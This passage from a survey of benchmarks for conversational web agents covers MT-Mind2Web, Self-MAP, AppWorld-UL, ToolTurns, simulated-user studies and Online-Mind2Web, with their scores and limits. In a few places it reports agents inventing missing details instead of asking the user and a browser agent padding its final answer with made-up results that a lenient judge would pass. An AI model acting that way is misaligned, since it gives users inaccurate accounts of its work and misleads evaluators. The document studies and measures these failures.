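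Kerboua and colleagues mainly wanted to shorten the page. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the accessibility tree with numbered lines and picks the ranges likely to matter for the agent's next actions. On WebLINX, this removed 72% of the page text and left the score about the same, at 14.1. On WebArena, a similar cut lowered the success rate from 32.3% to 24.9%. They suggest that heavy cuts make a page too unlike those the model was trained on. Keeping more of the page's structure recovered most of the loss.

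The difference between the two benchmarks is probably also due to their tasks. An agent needs only the part of the page that matters for one action to score on a WebLINX step, while in WebArena a missing detail can send the agent to the wrong page.

Kerboua and colleagues also tried choosing parts of the page by similarity to the request alone, much as dense markup ranking does but without training on WebLINX. The score fell to 10.0. This method can leave out changes made by earlier actions, such as a menu that is now open, which an agent may need to see to choose its next action.

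## MT-Mind2Web: single instructions rewritten as conversations

For MT-Mind2Web, annotators wrote the user's messages to fit actions that other people had already recorded for Mind2Web, a collection of tasks with one instruction each. The conversations are therefore constructed, whereas those in WebLINX took place between two people.

### The recordings in Mind2Web

Mind2Web has 2,350 tasks on 137 websites popular in the US, covering travel, shopping, entertainment, services and information. Deng, Gu and colleagues hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to propose tasks and then demonstrate them. Each task had to state a goal, such as finding out tomorrow's weather in New York, instead of listing the clicks. A demonstration takes 7.3 actions on average.

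Each action consists of a target element and an operation, which can be clicking, typing text or choosing from a menu. The workers practised beforehand and closed any pop-ups. Deng, Gu and colleagues later deleted unneeded actions from 187 tasks and reworded 390 descriptions to match what the workers had done. As in WebLINX, the recordings are therefore tidier than ordinary browsing.

Deng, Gu and colleagues also built an agent, MindAct, which the MT-Mind2Web study uses as a baseline. A page has 1,135 elements on average, so a small language model first picks the 50 that best fit the task and the actions so far. These include the right element in 85% to 89% of steps. A second model then chooses among the candidates five at a time, with a "none" option, and the elements it picks go into further rounds until at most one is left. The second model also predicts the operation.

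### From tasks to conversations

Deng, Zhang and colleagues kept the recorded actions and changed the instructions in three stages:

1. *Grouping.* They combined tasks from the same website that involve the same things or the same kind of request.
2. *Splitting.* ChatGPT divided long action sequences into parts, one for every four actions, rounded up. A task with nine actions would become three parts. Annotators checked that each part made sense and could rearrange the division. They accepted 98.5% of ChatGPT's divisions.
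3. *Rewriting.* Annotators gave each part its own message, using pronouns or leaving words out where a message would repeat an earlier one.

In the paper's example, two original instructions are about booking tickets on a site called TicketCenter. The first instruction becomes two messages. One mentions a ticket for WWE, a wrestling show, and the next refers to the ticket as "one". The third message is about the other booking but leaves out the verb "book", and the fourth omits details already given in the third.

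MT-Mind2Web has 720 conversations, each with about five user turns and about three actions per turn. Conversations average between 14 and 15 actions, twice the Mind2Web average, so a typical conversation probably joins about two of the original tasks.

In another conversation, on eBay, the user asks for new laptops, which takes two actions. The user then sets a price range of $400 to $500, which takes four, and asks for free shipping, which takes one click. Finally, the user writes "Search 'xbox series x console'", and the agent has to predict the next action.

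### Messages without replies

The user's messages stay the same whatever the agent does. The agent can't send messages, because its only operations are clicking, typing into the page and choosing from a menu. It never needs to ask a question, since every user message comes with a recorded sequence of actions that carries it out. WebLINX, which uses human conversations, does include steps where the right action is to write to the user. Because the pages are static, an agent that fails to find the WWE ticket in MT-Mind2Web still starts the next user turn on the page the recording had reached.

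The user in MT-Mind2Web also learns nothing from the pages, because the workers decided each goal before it was split into messages. Real users often work differently. For *RealWebAssist*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to complete open-ended tasks, such as buying an outfit for a formal event, by giving spoken instructions to an experimenter who operated the computer. They looked for information first, and some changed their minds after reading product reviews.

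Some MT-Mind2Web messages require less memory of the conversation than they seem to. For example, "Set price from $400 to $500" doesn't mention laptops, but the recorded page already shows laptop results, so an agent can fill in the price boxes without knowing what the user is shopping for. Testing a model without the earlier messages would show how often this happens, but Deng, Zhang and colleagues didn't include such a test in their published comparisons.

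### The four measures

MT-Mind2Web takes its first three measures from Mind2Web and adds a fourth:

- *Element accuracy* is the share of steps in which the model chose an acceptable element.
- *Operation F1* compares the words of the predicted operation with those of the recorded one. If the recording has "TYPE laptop" and the model predicts "TYPE new laptop", two of the three predicted words match and no recorded word is missing, so the score is 0.8.
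- *Step success rate* counts a step only if both the element and the operation are right. The "new laptop" step fails.
- *Turn success rate* counts a user turn only if every step in it succeeds.

The rule for elements is looser than WebLINX's, under which clicking an icon inside a button can score 0.1. Mind2Web accepts the nearest clickable element around the recorded target and everything visible inside that element. This still rejects some good answers. *ScribeAgent* (2024) accepted more of the elements nested inside the recorded one, which raised its agent's element accuracy and task success on Mind2Web by 8% on average.

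### Self-MAP: choosing what to remember

By the fifth user turn, the history includes several messages, a dozen or so actions and a long web page for each action. The models in this study could take in only 2,048 tokens. Deng, Zhang and colleagues therefore propose Self-MAP (self-reflective memory-augmented planning), which selects parts of the history and shortens them.

Self-MAP stores each past action with its page, the user's message and the actions that came before it in the same user turn. For the Xbox request, the memory holds seven such entries. The method then works as follows:

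1. *Retrieval.* An embedding model converts the current message, and any actions already taken for it, into a list of numbers. It does the same for each memory entry, and Self-MAP keeps the three most similar entries. For the Xbox request, these are the click on the search button, the typing of "laptop" into the search box, and the click on "Free Shipping".
2. *Simplification.* The small ranking model from MindAct removes page elements that have little to do with the request.
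3. *Reflection.* GPT-3.5 writes a sentence on why each remembered action made sense, for example that typing "laptop" follows from the request for laptops and the presence of a search box.
4. *Planning.* A Flan-T5 model, fine-tuned on the training conversations, reads all this with the current page and writes out the next element and operation.

In the example, the model correctly types "xbox series x console" into the search box. Synapse, another method that retrieves earlier examples, presses the search button before typing anything.

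The test is static and Self-MAP's memory contains the recorded actions, so it in effect receives correct worked examples from the website it is using. Its "reflection" therefore doesn't involve studying its own failed attempts, although the term often means that. On a live site, its memory would also contain its own mistakes, and retrieving those could mislead it.

### Results

The next table gives turn success rates in percent for two sizes of Flan-T5. "Tasks" means new tasks on websites in the training data. "Sites" means new websites, including Redbox and NFL. "Subdomains" means digital products and hotels, two categories absent from the training data.

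| Method | Smaller model: tasks | Sites | Subdomains | Larger model: tasks | Sites | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct, with the whole history | 14.2 | 15.2 | 15.7 | 26.0 | 12.4 | 21.8 |
| MindAct, with rewritten messages | 16.1 | 9.6 | 13.2 | 19.8 | 12.2 | 15.6 |
| MindAct, with the first three turns | 18.4 | 15.3 | 17.7 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 21.4 |
| Synapse | 18.4 | 13.7 | 16.0 | 23.2 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
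| Self-MAP | 24.7 | 18.2 | 20.8 | 26.6 | 15.7 | 25.4 |

With the smaller model, Self-MAP beats the best other method by 6.3, 2.9 and 3.1 points on the three test sets. With the larger one, its lead shrinks to 0.2 points on new tasks and 0.5 on new websites, and its step success on new tasks is below plain MindAct's, at 51.7% against 53.2%. Deng, Zhang and colleagues describe Self-MAP's lead as consistent and substantial, but the test sets contain only 34, 42 and 44 conversations, so gaps of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

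They also removed one part of Self-MAP at a time, using the smaller model:

| Version | Tasks | Sites | Subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 24.7 | 18.2 | 20.8 |
| Chooses from a list instead of writing out the element | 22.2 | 15.5 | 17.7 |
| Without simplified pages | 20.7 | 16.6 | 15.9 |
| Without GPT-3.5's explanations | 23.2 | 18.1 | 17.8 |
| History in order, without retrieval | 21.6 | 17.2 | 17.8 |

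Shorter pages helped most on average, which makes sense for a model with so little room. GPT-3.5's explanations helped least.

In the second row, Self-MAP chooses from a list, as MindAct does, so the two can be compared more directly. Self-MAP gets 22.2, 15.5 and 17.7, and MindAct with the first three turns gets 18.4, 15.3 and 17.7. On new websites and subdomains, selecting memories therefore worked about as well as always using the start of the conversation. Most of Self-MAP's advantage there seems to come from the format of the answer.

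### From steps to user turns

With the smaller model, Self-MAP got 47.1% of steps right on new tasks. A user turn in that test set has 3.16 steps on average. If every step had the same chance of success, independent of the others, a user turn of that length would succeed with probability

$$0.471^{3.16} \approx 0.09.$$

The observed turn success rate is 24.7%, well over twice as high. There are at least two likely reasons.

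One is that user turns differ in length. The eBay messages take two, four and one actions, and a single-step turn succeeds 47.1% of the time. Suppose half of all user turns had one step and half had five. The average would be three steps, but the expected success rate would be

$$\frac{0.471 + 0.471^5}{2} \approx 0.25.$$

The real lengths are probably less extreme than this, so they may explain only part of the difference.

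The other reason is that some user turns are easier than others, so correct steps tend to fall in the same turns. If the model got 80% of steps right in half of the turns and 14% in the other half, the average would still be about 47%. With 3.16 steps in every turn, it would complete about 49% of the easy turns and almost none of the hard ones, which is again about 25% overall. A request that repeats an earlier one, such as a second search, could well be one of the easy turns.

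The calculation is also approximate because of how the scores are averaged. Deng, Zhang and colleagues average "per task" before averaging over all tasks, and the documentation in *MT-Mind2Web Dataset* uses "task" for a conversation and "subtask" for a user turn. The score of 24.7% fits this reading, because it can't be a simple share of the 191 user turns in the test set, where 47 turns would give 24.6% and 48 would give 25.1%. A user turn in a short conversation therefore probably counts for more than a turn in a long one, so the simple average of 3.16 steps may not be quite the right exponent.

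Deng, Zhang and colleagues do not report how often an agent gets a whole conversation right. On the same reading, the rate on new tasks can't be above 24.7%, because each fully correct conversation counts as 100% in the average. With more than five user turns per conversation, the rate is probably far lower.

Even recorded pages can be used to measure success over a whole series of instructions. Ye and colleagues count a task as successful only if the agent carries out every instruction correctly. Their 107 tasks average about 18 instructions. The best set-up without extra training, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 65.4% of steps right and completed 12.1% of tasks. If errors were independent, success on a task of average length would be extremely rare, so correct steps are concentrated in some tasks here too.

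### Why the scores can't be compared with Mind2Web's

MindAct with the smaller Flan-T5 completed 4.0% of Mind2Web's tasks on familiar websites and 14.2% of user turns in MT-Mind2Web. The completion rate was higher in MT-Mind2Web because a user turn needs about three correct actions in a row, while a Mind2Web task needs about seven. The agent's step success was lower in MT-Mind2Web, at 36.6% against 41.0%, so the higher completion rate doesn't show that conversation made the work easier.

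A fair comparison would use the same original tasks in both forms and count a split task as successful only if the agent got every part right.

Step success is easier to compare, although the test tasks and training data differ. Across the two model sizes and three test sets, MindAct's step success is higher in MT-Mind2Web than in Mind2Web in four of six cases, with differences ranging from 4.4 points lower to 3.9 points higher. The shortened messages therefore don't seem to make individual steps much harder, perhaps because the page contains much of what the messages leave out.

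Deng, Zhang and colleagues argue that conversation makes unfamiliar websites harder. They cite results for individual websites, where the gap between new tasks and the other two test sets grows from 10 points in Mind2Web to 20. In their table of average results, MindAct's gap in step success is 14 to 17 points with the larger model but 1 to 7 with the smaller one, so the evidence is mixed.

### Rewriting each message so it stands alone

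Pronouns and missing words may be what makes the conversations difficult. To test this, Deng, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite each message as a complete instruction before passing it to MindAct.

Turn success fell in five of the six comparisons with plain MindAct, by up to 6.2 points. It rose only for the smaller model on new tasks, from 14.2% to 16.1%. Step success rose in three comparisons and fell in three.

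Deng, Zhang and colleagues blame poor rewriting, citing the Xbox request as an example. GPT-3.5 turned it into a search for the console "with free shipping and a price range from $400 to $500", carrying over conditions that the user had set for laptops. In the recording, those conditions no longer apply. A human assistant might ask whether free shipping still mattered, but the agent in this test can't ask questions.

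However, the rewriting may not have caused this error. With or without the extra conditions, the right first action is to type into the search box. MindAct pressed the search button instead, as Synapse did with the original message.

The comparison also seems to change two things at once. Plain MindAct receives the whole conversation, including the recorded actions, while the other version apparently receives only the rewritten instruction. The recorded actions serve as worked examples from the same website, and they may have helped plain MindAct more than the unclear messages hurt it.

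A stronger model would probably avoid adding the laptop price to the Xbox search, but it would still be limited by its input. GPT-3.5 received only the user's earlier messages, not the pages. In one example from its instructions, a user asks for the most popular baby girl's name and then for its popularity in 2015. The sample answer still uses the phrase "current most popular baby girl name" because the actual name appears only on the website.

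Ye and colleagues gave the rewriting model, GPT-4o, more context by showing it the current screenshot and a written history of the last ten steps. It turned each spoken instruction into a simple one for UGround, a model that finds where to click. Step accuracy rose from 47.7% to 66.4%, and task success from zero to 10.3%. UGround is made for simple descriptions of page elements, so rewriting could help it more than it could help MindAct, which was trained on the conversations themselves.

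A stronger model can still make mistakes when rewriting instructions. In one case, a user opened the first two search results in new tabs, then asked to look at "the first one we just opened". Claude 3.7 Sonnet took this to mean the first search result instead of the first new tab. GPT-4o did worse when it received more than ten steps of history, so more context alone doesn't solve the problem.

These results suggest that a current model with access to the pages would rewrite the messages much better than GPT-3.5 did. But if most failures come from choosing the wrong element on the page rather than from unclear messages, even perfect rewriting would do little to raise turn success.

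### Work since 2025

There appear to be no published MT-Mind2Web results from 2025 or 2026, so the scores above are little evidence of how current models perform. Mind2Web itself is still in use. *Enhancing Web Agents with a Hierarchical Memory Tree* (2026) reports a step success rate of 48.5% on new tasks from familiar websites, compared with 52.0% for the best model of 2023. The 2023 model was trained on Mind2Web's own tasks, so the lower figure isn't evidence of a decline. *An Illusion of Progress* (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites.

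*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that also splits single instructions into several messages, but runs them on working websites. Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote each of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite as an opening request and a later message that adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a detail. The later message arrives while the agent is working, by default after 60% of the number of actions it took in an earlier run on the opening request alone. The benchmark scores the final result using WebArena's own checks, so the agent can take any route.

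Zou and colleagues also required every later message to be necessary for the correct result, and they read the messages themselves to check this. For comparison, they ran each agent on the opening request alone and judged the result against the user's final request. When the later message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 of the 165 tasks (55%) with the message and 22 (13%) without it. An agent in this test clearly has to use what the user says later, but it is uncertain whether many MT-Mind2Web messages require this. But Zou and colleagues' messages still don't depend on what the agent does, and an agent that asks a question gets no answer.

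## AppWorld-UL and ToolTurns: tasks with a simulated user who replies

Suppose a user asks an agent to return a shirt, and the order history lists two shirts. The agent should ask which one, but in WebLINX or MT-Mind2Web it would get no answer.

A simulated user removes this limit. The tester gives a language model private information, such as that the user means the Nike shirt, and gives the agent an extra action for sending messages. When the agent asks a question, the model replies before the agent's next step. The agent can then use the answer to finish the task instead of guessing and risking returning the wrong shirt.

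User messages that are fixed in advance can also distort comparisons between models. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with chat assistants that have no browser, using scenarios that one model had passed with a simulated user and another had failed. The failing model passed 45.8% of the time when it was given the user messages from the passing model's conversation, and the passing model failed 54.2% of the time when it was given those from the failing model's conversation. Only 3.6% of results changed when a model was given the messages from its own earlier conversation. A model's result therefore seems to depend partly on whether the model in the original conversation passed or failed.

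AppWorld-UL and ToolTurns both have a simulated user, but neither uses browser pages. The agent works through application programming interfaces (APIs), which are commands that one program offers to others. For example, it can get a list of past orders by calling a command, so it never has to find a button or read a cluttered page. These benchmarks therefore test how an agent deals with a user, but not how it handles a website.

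### AppWorld-UL: gaps that only the user can fill

AppWorld is an older benchmark with simulated versions of nine everyday apps, including Amazon and Spotify, and about 475 API commands. Its instructions contain everything the agent needs. Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *AppWorld-UL*, published in July 2026, changed these tasks by hand so that the agent has to consult the user. Each change took about six hours to design and check. There are three types:

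- *Clarification.* The instruction leaves out a detail. "Return the Nike shirt purchased on January 15" becomes "return the shirt I bought last week", and the order history contains several shirts from that week.
- *Reporting that a task is impossible.* In one task, the user wants an email forwarded to an address that doesn't exist. The agent gets an error and has to tell the user, who then supplies the right address.
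- *Seeking approval.* In another task, the user is buying things for a brother who often forgets to mention items, so the agent has to check if the money he sent doesn't match the total. It doesn't match, and the user adds a paper shredder to the order.

Chen and colleagues made all three versions of 34 task templates, with three tasks for each version, for a total of 306 tasks. Another 210 tasks combine types, 186 with two types and 24 with all three.

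The authors created each gap themselves, so they know exactly what the agent has to find out. They store this information as a list of questions and answers, which averages 2.5 questions in the combined tasks. The simulated user checks whether the agent's question matches one on the list. If it does, the user gives the stored answer in natural wording. Otherwise, it deflects with a reply like "Please decide it yourself".

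To score functional correctness, a program compares the apps' databases before and after the task and checks for every expected change and no others. The main score also requires the agent to have asked every question on the list, so an agent that guesses correctly instead of asking fails. Extra questions don't lower the score.

| Agent | Clarification | Impossible | Approval | Combined | All 516 tasks |
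|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, writing code | 50.0% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 35.7% | 48.6% |
| GLM 5.1, writing code | 36.3% | 51.0% | 66.7% | 20.9% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, calling commands directly | 33.3% | 25.5% | 36.3% | 20.9% | 27.3% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did best overall, but it completed all three tasks from a template only 30.2% of the time. The software around the model made a large difference, as it did on WebArena. Claude scored 21 points higher when it could write short programs that call the commands.

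Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 under different conditions to find out how much of the difficulty comes from dealing with the user. It scored 41.8% in the normal test, 78.1% when it received all the user's answers at the start, and 12.8% when the user refused to answer anything. On the original AppWorld tasks, which have no missing information, it scored 85.3%. Most of the drop from 85.3% to 41.8% therefore comes from having to notice what is missing and get it from the user.

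The normal score also requires the agent to ask, but this probably makes little difference, because agents asked every expected question in the tasks they completed. In the tasks they failed, they asked only 37% to 40% of the expected questions. Some agents never noticed the problem, and some noticed it but invented the missing detail. Others asked too vaguely to get a useful answer, or got the answer but then forgot an earlier requirement.

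### InteractComp: agents that could ask but don't

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang et al., 2026) found the same reluctance in agents that search the web. Each of its 210 questions describes a little-known target using only features it shares with something more famous. The agent can search, ask a simulated user a yes-or-no question, or give its answer. The user knows the target's distinctive features and replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know". These short replies keep the user from giving away too much and force the agent to think of a specific possibility to check.

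GPT-5 got the best score, 13.73%. The best score rose to 71.50% when the question included the distinctive features. Raising the limit from 5 to 20 rounds lifted accuracy only from 14% to 20%, because the models asked few additional questions. Accuracy rose to 40% when they had to ask before answering, so they could evidently use the user's replies but had been answering too soon.

The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may ask more readily. The scores are also low partly because questions were revised if two of three test models, one of them GPT-5, could answer them without the user's help.

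An agent that cannot ask the user questions does even worse. In *AmbiBench* (2026), which uses phone apps, the agent AutoGLM completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones.

### ToolTurns: requests that build on the last answer

An AppWorld-UL task ends when the agent completes it, but in *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, November 2026) the user then asks for something else. *ToolTurns* has 2,620 problems that draw on 1,827 tools from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for APIs. Each problem starts with a vague request, and the user holds back two to four details.

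In one problem, the user has heard about "a big game coming up soon" and wants to know when it is. The withheld details are "NBA", "Los Angeles", "Lakers" and "October". The agent can choose from 48 commands, covering basketball data, web search and geography. It should first find out which sport and team the user means. The simulated user, a Qwen3-32B model, reveals the relevant details when asked.

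After the agent answers, the simulated user reads the conversation and makes a new request that builds on it. This happens twice, so each conversation has three scored requests. Any replies the user gives to the agent's questions are additional user turns.

The simulated user's follow-ups depend on the agent's answers, so two agents rarely get the same follow-ups. This resembles real use, but it makes scores harder to compare, because an agent that gives thin answers might get easier or harder follow-ups than one that gives full answers.

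Most requests are for information and leave no database changes to inspect, so another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judges whether the agent fully resolved each request. Its verdicts agreed well with human ones (Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The tools return stored responses or, where none exists, responses generated by a language model. An answer therefore has to be consistent with the tools' output, even if that output is false.

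| Model | First request | First follow-up | Second follow-up | All three resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.1% | 64.8% | 64.8% | 37.7% |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 73.5% | 65.5% | 63.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6% | 55.9% | 55.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.2% | 51.5% | 49.0% | 24.9% |

All nine models in the study scored lower on both follow-ups than on the first request. Part of this decline may come from the judge rather than from models losing track of the conversation. The judge receives only the tool results from the current request, so an agent that correctly reuses an earlier result can appear to have made it up. Gholami and colleagues say they haven't established how much this affects the decline. Separately, in 56.1% of its conversations, GPT-OSS-120B wrote an answer without using the command that closes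 a request.

Conversation quality is also a poor guide to whether a model resolves the request. Gholami and colleagues had the judge rate each conversation for qualities such as consistency and efficiency. GPT-5.4-mini scored highest, but it resolved only 56.3% of requests, the second-lowest share of the nine models.

To improve the simulated user, a checker examines each message before it goes out for eleven kinds of fault, such as ignoring the context, and a fixer rewrites the message if necessary. In a test on 1,272 messages, the fixer rewrote 536. A separate set of fixed rules found 335 defects in these messages before rewriting and 197 afterwards. People who compared 120 pairs of messages, without knowing which had been rewritten, preferred the rewritten one in 76.

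### When the request changes along the way

Writing and scoring new conversations is expensive. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, describe a method from July 2026 that reuses existing single-message tests and their answers. It works backwards from the original task:

1. A language model separates the task into a goal and its details, such as finding a restaurant that is vegan and in Brooklyn.
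2. It invents wrong values for some details, such as New York in general, and an earlier task that leads naturally to this one, such as choosing a place to meet.
3. A program spreads all this over several messages. The user moves from the earlier task to the restaurant, corrects "New York" to "Brooklyn", and mentions being vegan later on.

By the last message, the user's request matches the original task, so the original checker can score the result. In the main test, each conversation has two changes of task, two corrections and two added details. The next table gives accuracy in percent, first when the user gives the full task in one message, then with the evolving conversation.

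| Model | School mathematics | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 / 80.5 | 80 / 71 | 65 / 57 | 86 / 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 / 82.0 | 75 / 72 | 51 / 40 | 86 / 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 / 79.5 | 75 / 68 | 55 / 52 | 86 / 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 / 78.5 | 76 / 53 | 36 / 15 | 76 / 76 |

The clearest result is the drop in mathematics, where all nine models lost between 15 and 22 points on problems they could almost always solve from a single message. The other results are less certain because they rest on 100 tasks, or only 50 for software repair. Three models not in the table fell to zero on software repair. Tack and colleagues report that agents such as GPT 5.1 used up their tool calls, so these zeros may reflect the limit on calls more than any misunderstanding of the user.

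The user's messages in these tests follow a script by default, and none of the tasks involves operating a website. Browser tests in which the user's request changes also use messages written in advance. In the WebArena-Lite tests by Zou and colleagues, agents that didn't receive the user's correction almost never reached the corrected goal. When Claude Opus 4.5 received the correction, it succeeded more than half the time within about 15 further actions.

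In *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the timing of each message depends on the agent's progress. A language model checks whether the agent has reached a stage that any successful attempt must reach, such as seeing a list of flights. When it has, the next message arrives, perhaps asking for nonstop flights only. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest success rate on the 181 browser tasks, at 43.1%.

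Five models also attempted 30 of the tasks with all the requirements given at the start and again with some added in later messages. Results were better with the later messages in 32% of cases, worse in 28%, and unchanged in 40%. The effect is much milder than the one Tack and colleagues found, perhaps because the user in these 30 tasks only adds requirements and never corrects anything or switches tasks.

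Rewriting instructions mostly lowered turn success in MT-Mind2Web, but it helped in *DynaRev* when the agent kept working in the same browser. Giving DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash all the instructions so far as one consolidated request raised the average share of requirements it met from 64.7% to 71.8% and reduced the number of steps it needed. Restarting the browser at each change lowered the share to 58.6%, because the agent had to repeat work.

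### Leaks, mistakes and unnatural behaviour

If a simulated user gives away information too early, invents facts or forgets its goal, the agent's score no longer measures what it is meant to. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how often these errors occur in the τ-bench family of tests, where a simulated customer talks to a customer-service agent that works through APIs. The study kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and tried seven models as the customer, on 375 tasks.

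The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the customer. Each task ran once per customer, so some of the 15-point range could be due to chance. The customer also broke at least one of its own instructions in 24.4% of successful conversations.

Most often, the customer volunteered information before the agent asked, such as by opening with a name and phone number. This changed the success rate by only about four points on average. However, in successful conversations with such a leak, the agent made about one fewer tool call, so it did less of the work the task was meant to test, which the score doesn't reflect. Customers also invented facts. One reported turning off a phone's airplane mode but never did so. Customers strayed from their goal less often, but this lowered the success rate by about 51 points.

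Jain and Sandhu recommend measuring the simulated user separately and choosing the cheapest model that is reliable enough. Even the best simulated user, Gemini 3.5 Flash, followed all its instructions in only 86.4% of conversations. The true figure may be lower, because the language model that graded the simulated users missed some errors. A mechanical check found 54 conversations in which the simulated user had skipped a required action, and 23 of those conversations had passed all the grader's criteria.

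The simulated user in AppWorld-UL has a narrower role, which probably reduces errors. It holds only a short list of answers and gives each one only in response to a matching question, so it has little to leak. Chen and colleagues read 312 of its replies and judged only 4 (1.3%) to be wrong. This rate counts single replies rather than whole conversations, so it can't be compared directly with the 24.4%. GPT-5.5's score ranged from 39.2% to 44.5% depending on which model played the user. That range is wider than the gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1, though much of it could be chance.

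TurnFlow instead uses fixed rules to limit the simulated user. One language model call reads the assistant's message, the rules decide what the user does next, and another call puts the decision into words. Changing the model that simulates the user altered pass rates by at most four percentage points.

Simulated users can behave differently from people even when they follow their instructions perfectly. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with people. According to a summary in *PersonaCUABench* (2026), 451 people took part, and the simulated customers were wordier and more polite than they were, and gave more complete information at the start. An agent that does well with simulated customers may still struggle with someone who types only a few words and expects it to ask for the rest. *PersonaCUABench* also cites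 *Lost in Simulation* (2026) as finding that tests with simulated users can give inaccurate estimates of how well agents serve speakers of some dialects.

### Working websites with a user who replies

No large browser benchmark appears to have a simulated user who writes answers to whatever the agent asks. The first tasks with such a user were about shopping. *ChatShop* (2024) adapts WebShop by leaving some details out of the shopper's first message. The agent can ask open questions or present a product. A language model that knows the target product plays the shopper, and answers the question or compares the product with what the shopper wants. *RealWorldShop* (2026) is similar but larger, with 3.28 million product entries and about 1,200 scenarios, one of which starts with a request for "something useful for my kitchen".

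*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) adds a simulated user to long desktop tasks, which take more than 250 steps on average. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), the benchmark has 108 tasks, some involving imitation websites and some requiring information or permission from the user. In the tests that *LongHorizon-Harness* reports, the same model served as the agent, the user and the evaluator. A user simulated by the agent's own model may be easier for the agent to interpret than a person.

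The closest match is a version of WebArena in *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026). The agent works on the shop, the forum and GitLab with the usual browser actions, plus one for asking the user a question. It starts from a request such as "I need to purchase something on an e-commerce shopping website", without the product's name, the price or even the login details. The final page determines whether it succeeded. The test is small, with 50 tasks and four simulated personalities for each. The requests are also so vague that an agent can hardly overlook the need to ask, whereas AppWorld-UL's gaps often appear only partway through the work. The hidden information about each task includes the reference answers, so a simulated user with access to all of it could give away the solution.

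*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) is a larger browser test, but the user's replies are fixed. The agent operates working copies of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps for someone wearing a camera, such as smart glasses, and sees recorded video of that person's surroundings. The user might ask for the tortillas on the kitchen counter and later want a spread as well. In 28 of the 200 main tasks, the video shows several things that the user could mean. When the agent asks its first question in these tasks, the user gives a prepared reply that identifies the right one, however the question was worded. Scoring depends only on the final state of the website, so an agent that guesses correctly without asking also passes.

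GPT-6.1 Terra did best, with 87.0%, and the weakest of the six main models got 39.0%. The average was 63.4%, compared with 86.1% on matched tasks in which a written instruction replaced the video. The main difficulty seems to be working out from the video what the user wants. Most of the gap probably has little to do with conversation, since the agents still averaged only 64.2% when they saw all the video before starting and nothing changed afterwards.

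## Online-Mind2Web: tasks on live websites

Online-Mind2Web tests agents on live websites. Most of the scores so far come from recordings, copies of websites or APIs, apart from WebShop's small test on Amazon and eBay. In Online-Mind2Web, the agent might have to find a FedEx shipping rate, list dermatologists who accept a certain insurance plan, or make a meme with a frog in the background. The user gives only one instruction, at the start, so this is a single-turn benchmark in an interactive environment, like WebArena.

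### Why the WebVoyager scores looked too high

In early 2025, the most widely used test on live websites was WebVoyager. According to Kara and colleagues, it has 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, including Amazon, Google Maps, Wikipedia and ESPN. OpenAI had reported a success rate close to 90% for its Operator agent, as had the developers of Browser Use, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a browser. At face value, these scores meant that agents could already do most everyday web tasks.

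In *An Illusion of Progress*, Xue, Qi and colleagues argued that WebVoyager was too easy. A language model had written many of its tasks, starting from modified Mind2Web tasks, and many needed very little work on the website itself. To measure this, they built an agent that can only write a Google query, open a result and check whether the answer is there. They judged its results on 100 WebVoyager tasks by hand and found that it succeeded on 51%.

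They also found that WebVoyager's automatic judge makes many mistakes. The judge is a language model that receives the run's screenshots and the agent's final answer, and agents sometimes make things up in their answers. In one task, the user wanted Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan. Browser Use's list included a car in Kenosha, Wisconsin, and another in Murrieta, California. A judge that trusts the answer will pass a run like this. Long runs also produce more screenshots than the judging model can handle well.

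The judge agreed with people on 74% of runs when it used GPT-4o and 79% when it used the newer o4-mini. These runs came from Online-Mind2Web, so the figures show that the judge is unreliable but don't measure how much it inflated any particular WebVoyager score.

### 300 tasks that still worked

Xue and colleagues first checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks. For 47% of them, the task was no longer valid or the recorded route was out of date. They kept 167 tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from an earlier live version called Mind2Web-Live, and wrote 75 new ones for high-traffic sites. This gave 300 tasks on 136 websites.

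Online-Mind2Web excludes ambiguous tasks and sites that use CAPTCHAs or similar bot protection. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it also removes difficulties that a real user's agent would face. The agent has little reason to ask the user anything when no task is ambiguous, and websites block it less often than they otherwise would.

The difficulty of a task depends on how many steps a person needed. There were originally 83 easy tasks (up to 5 steps), 143 medium ones (6 to 10) and 74 hard ones (11 or more). The agent starts on a specified website and is told not to use Google. The simple search agent solved 22% of a sample of 100 tasks, including nearly half of the easy ones and 3% of the hard ones.

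Most tasks involve finding or displaying something. None of the 20 examples in the paper requires the agent to place an order or send a message, so they don't test whether an agent can safely complete a purchase.

### Judging a run without a reference answer

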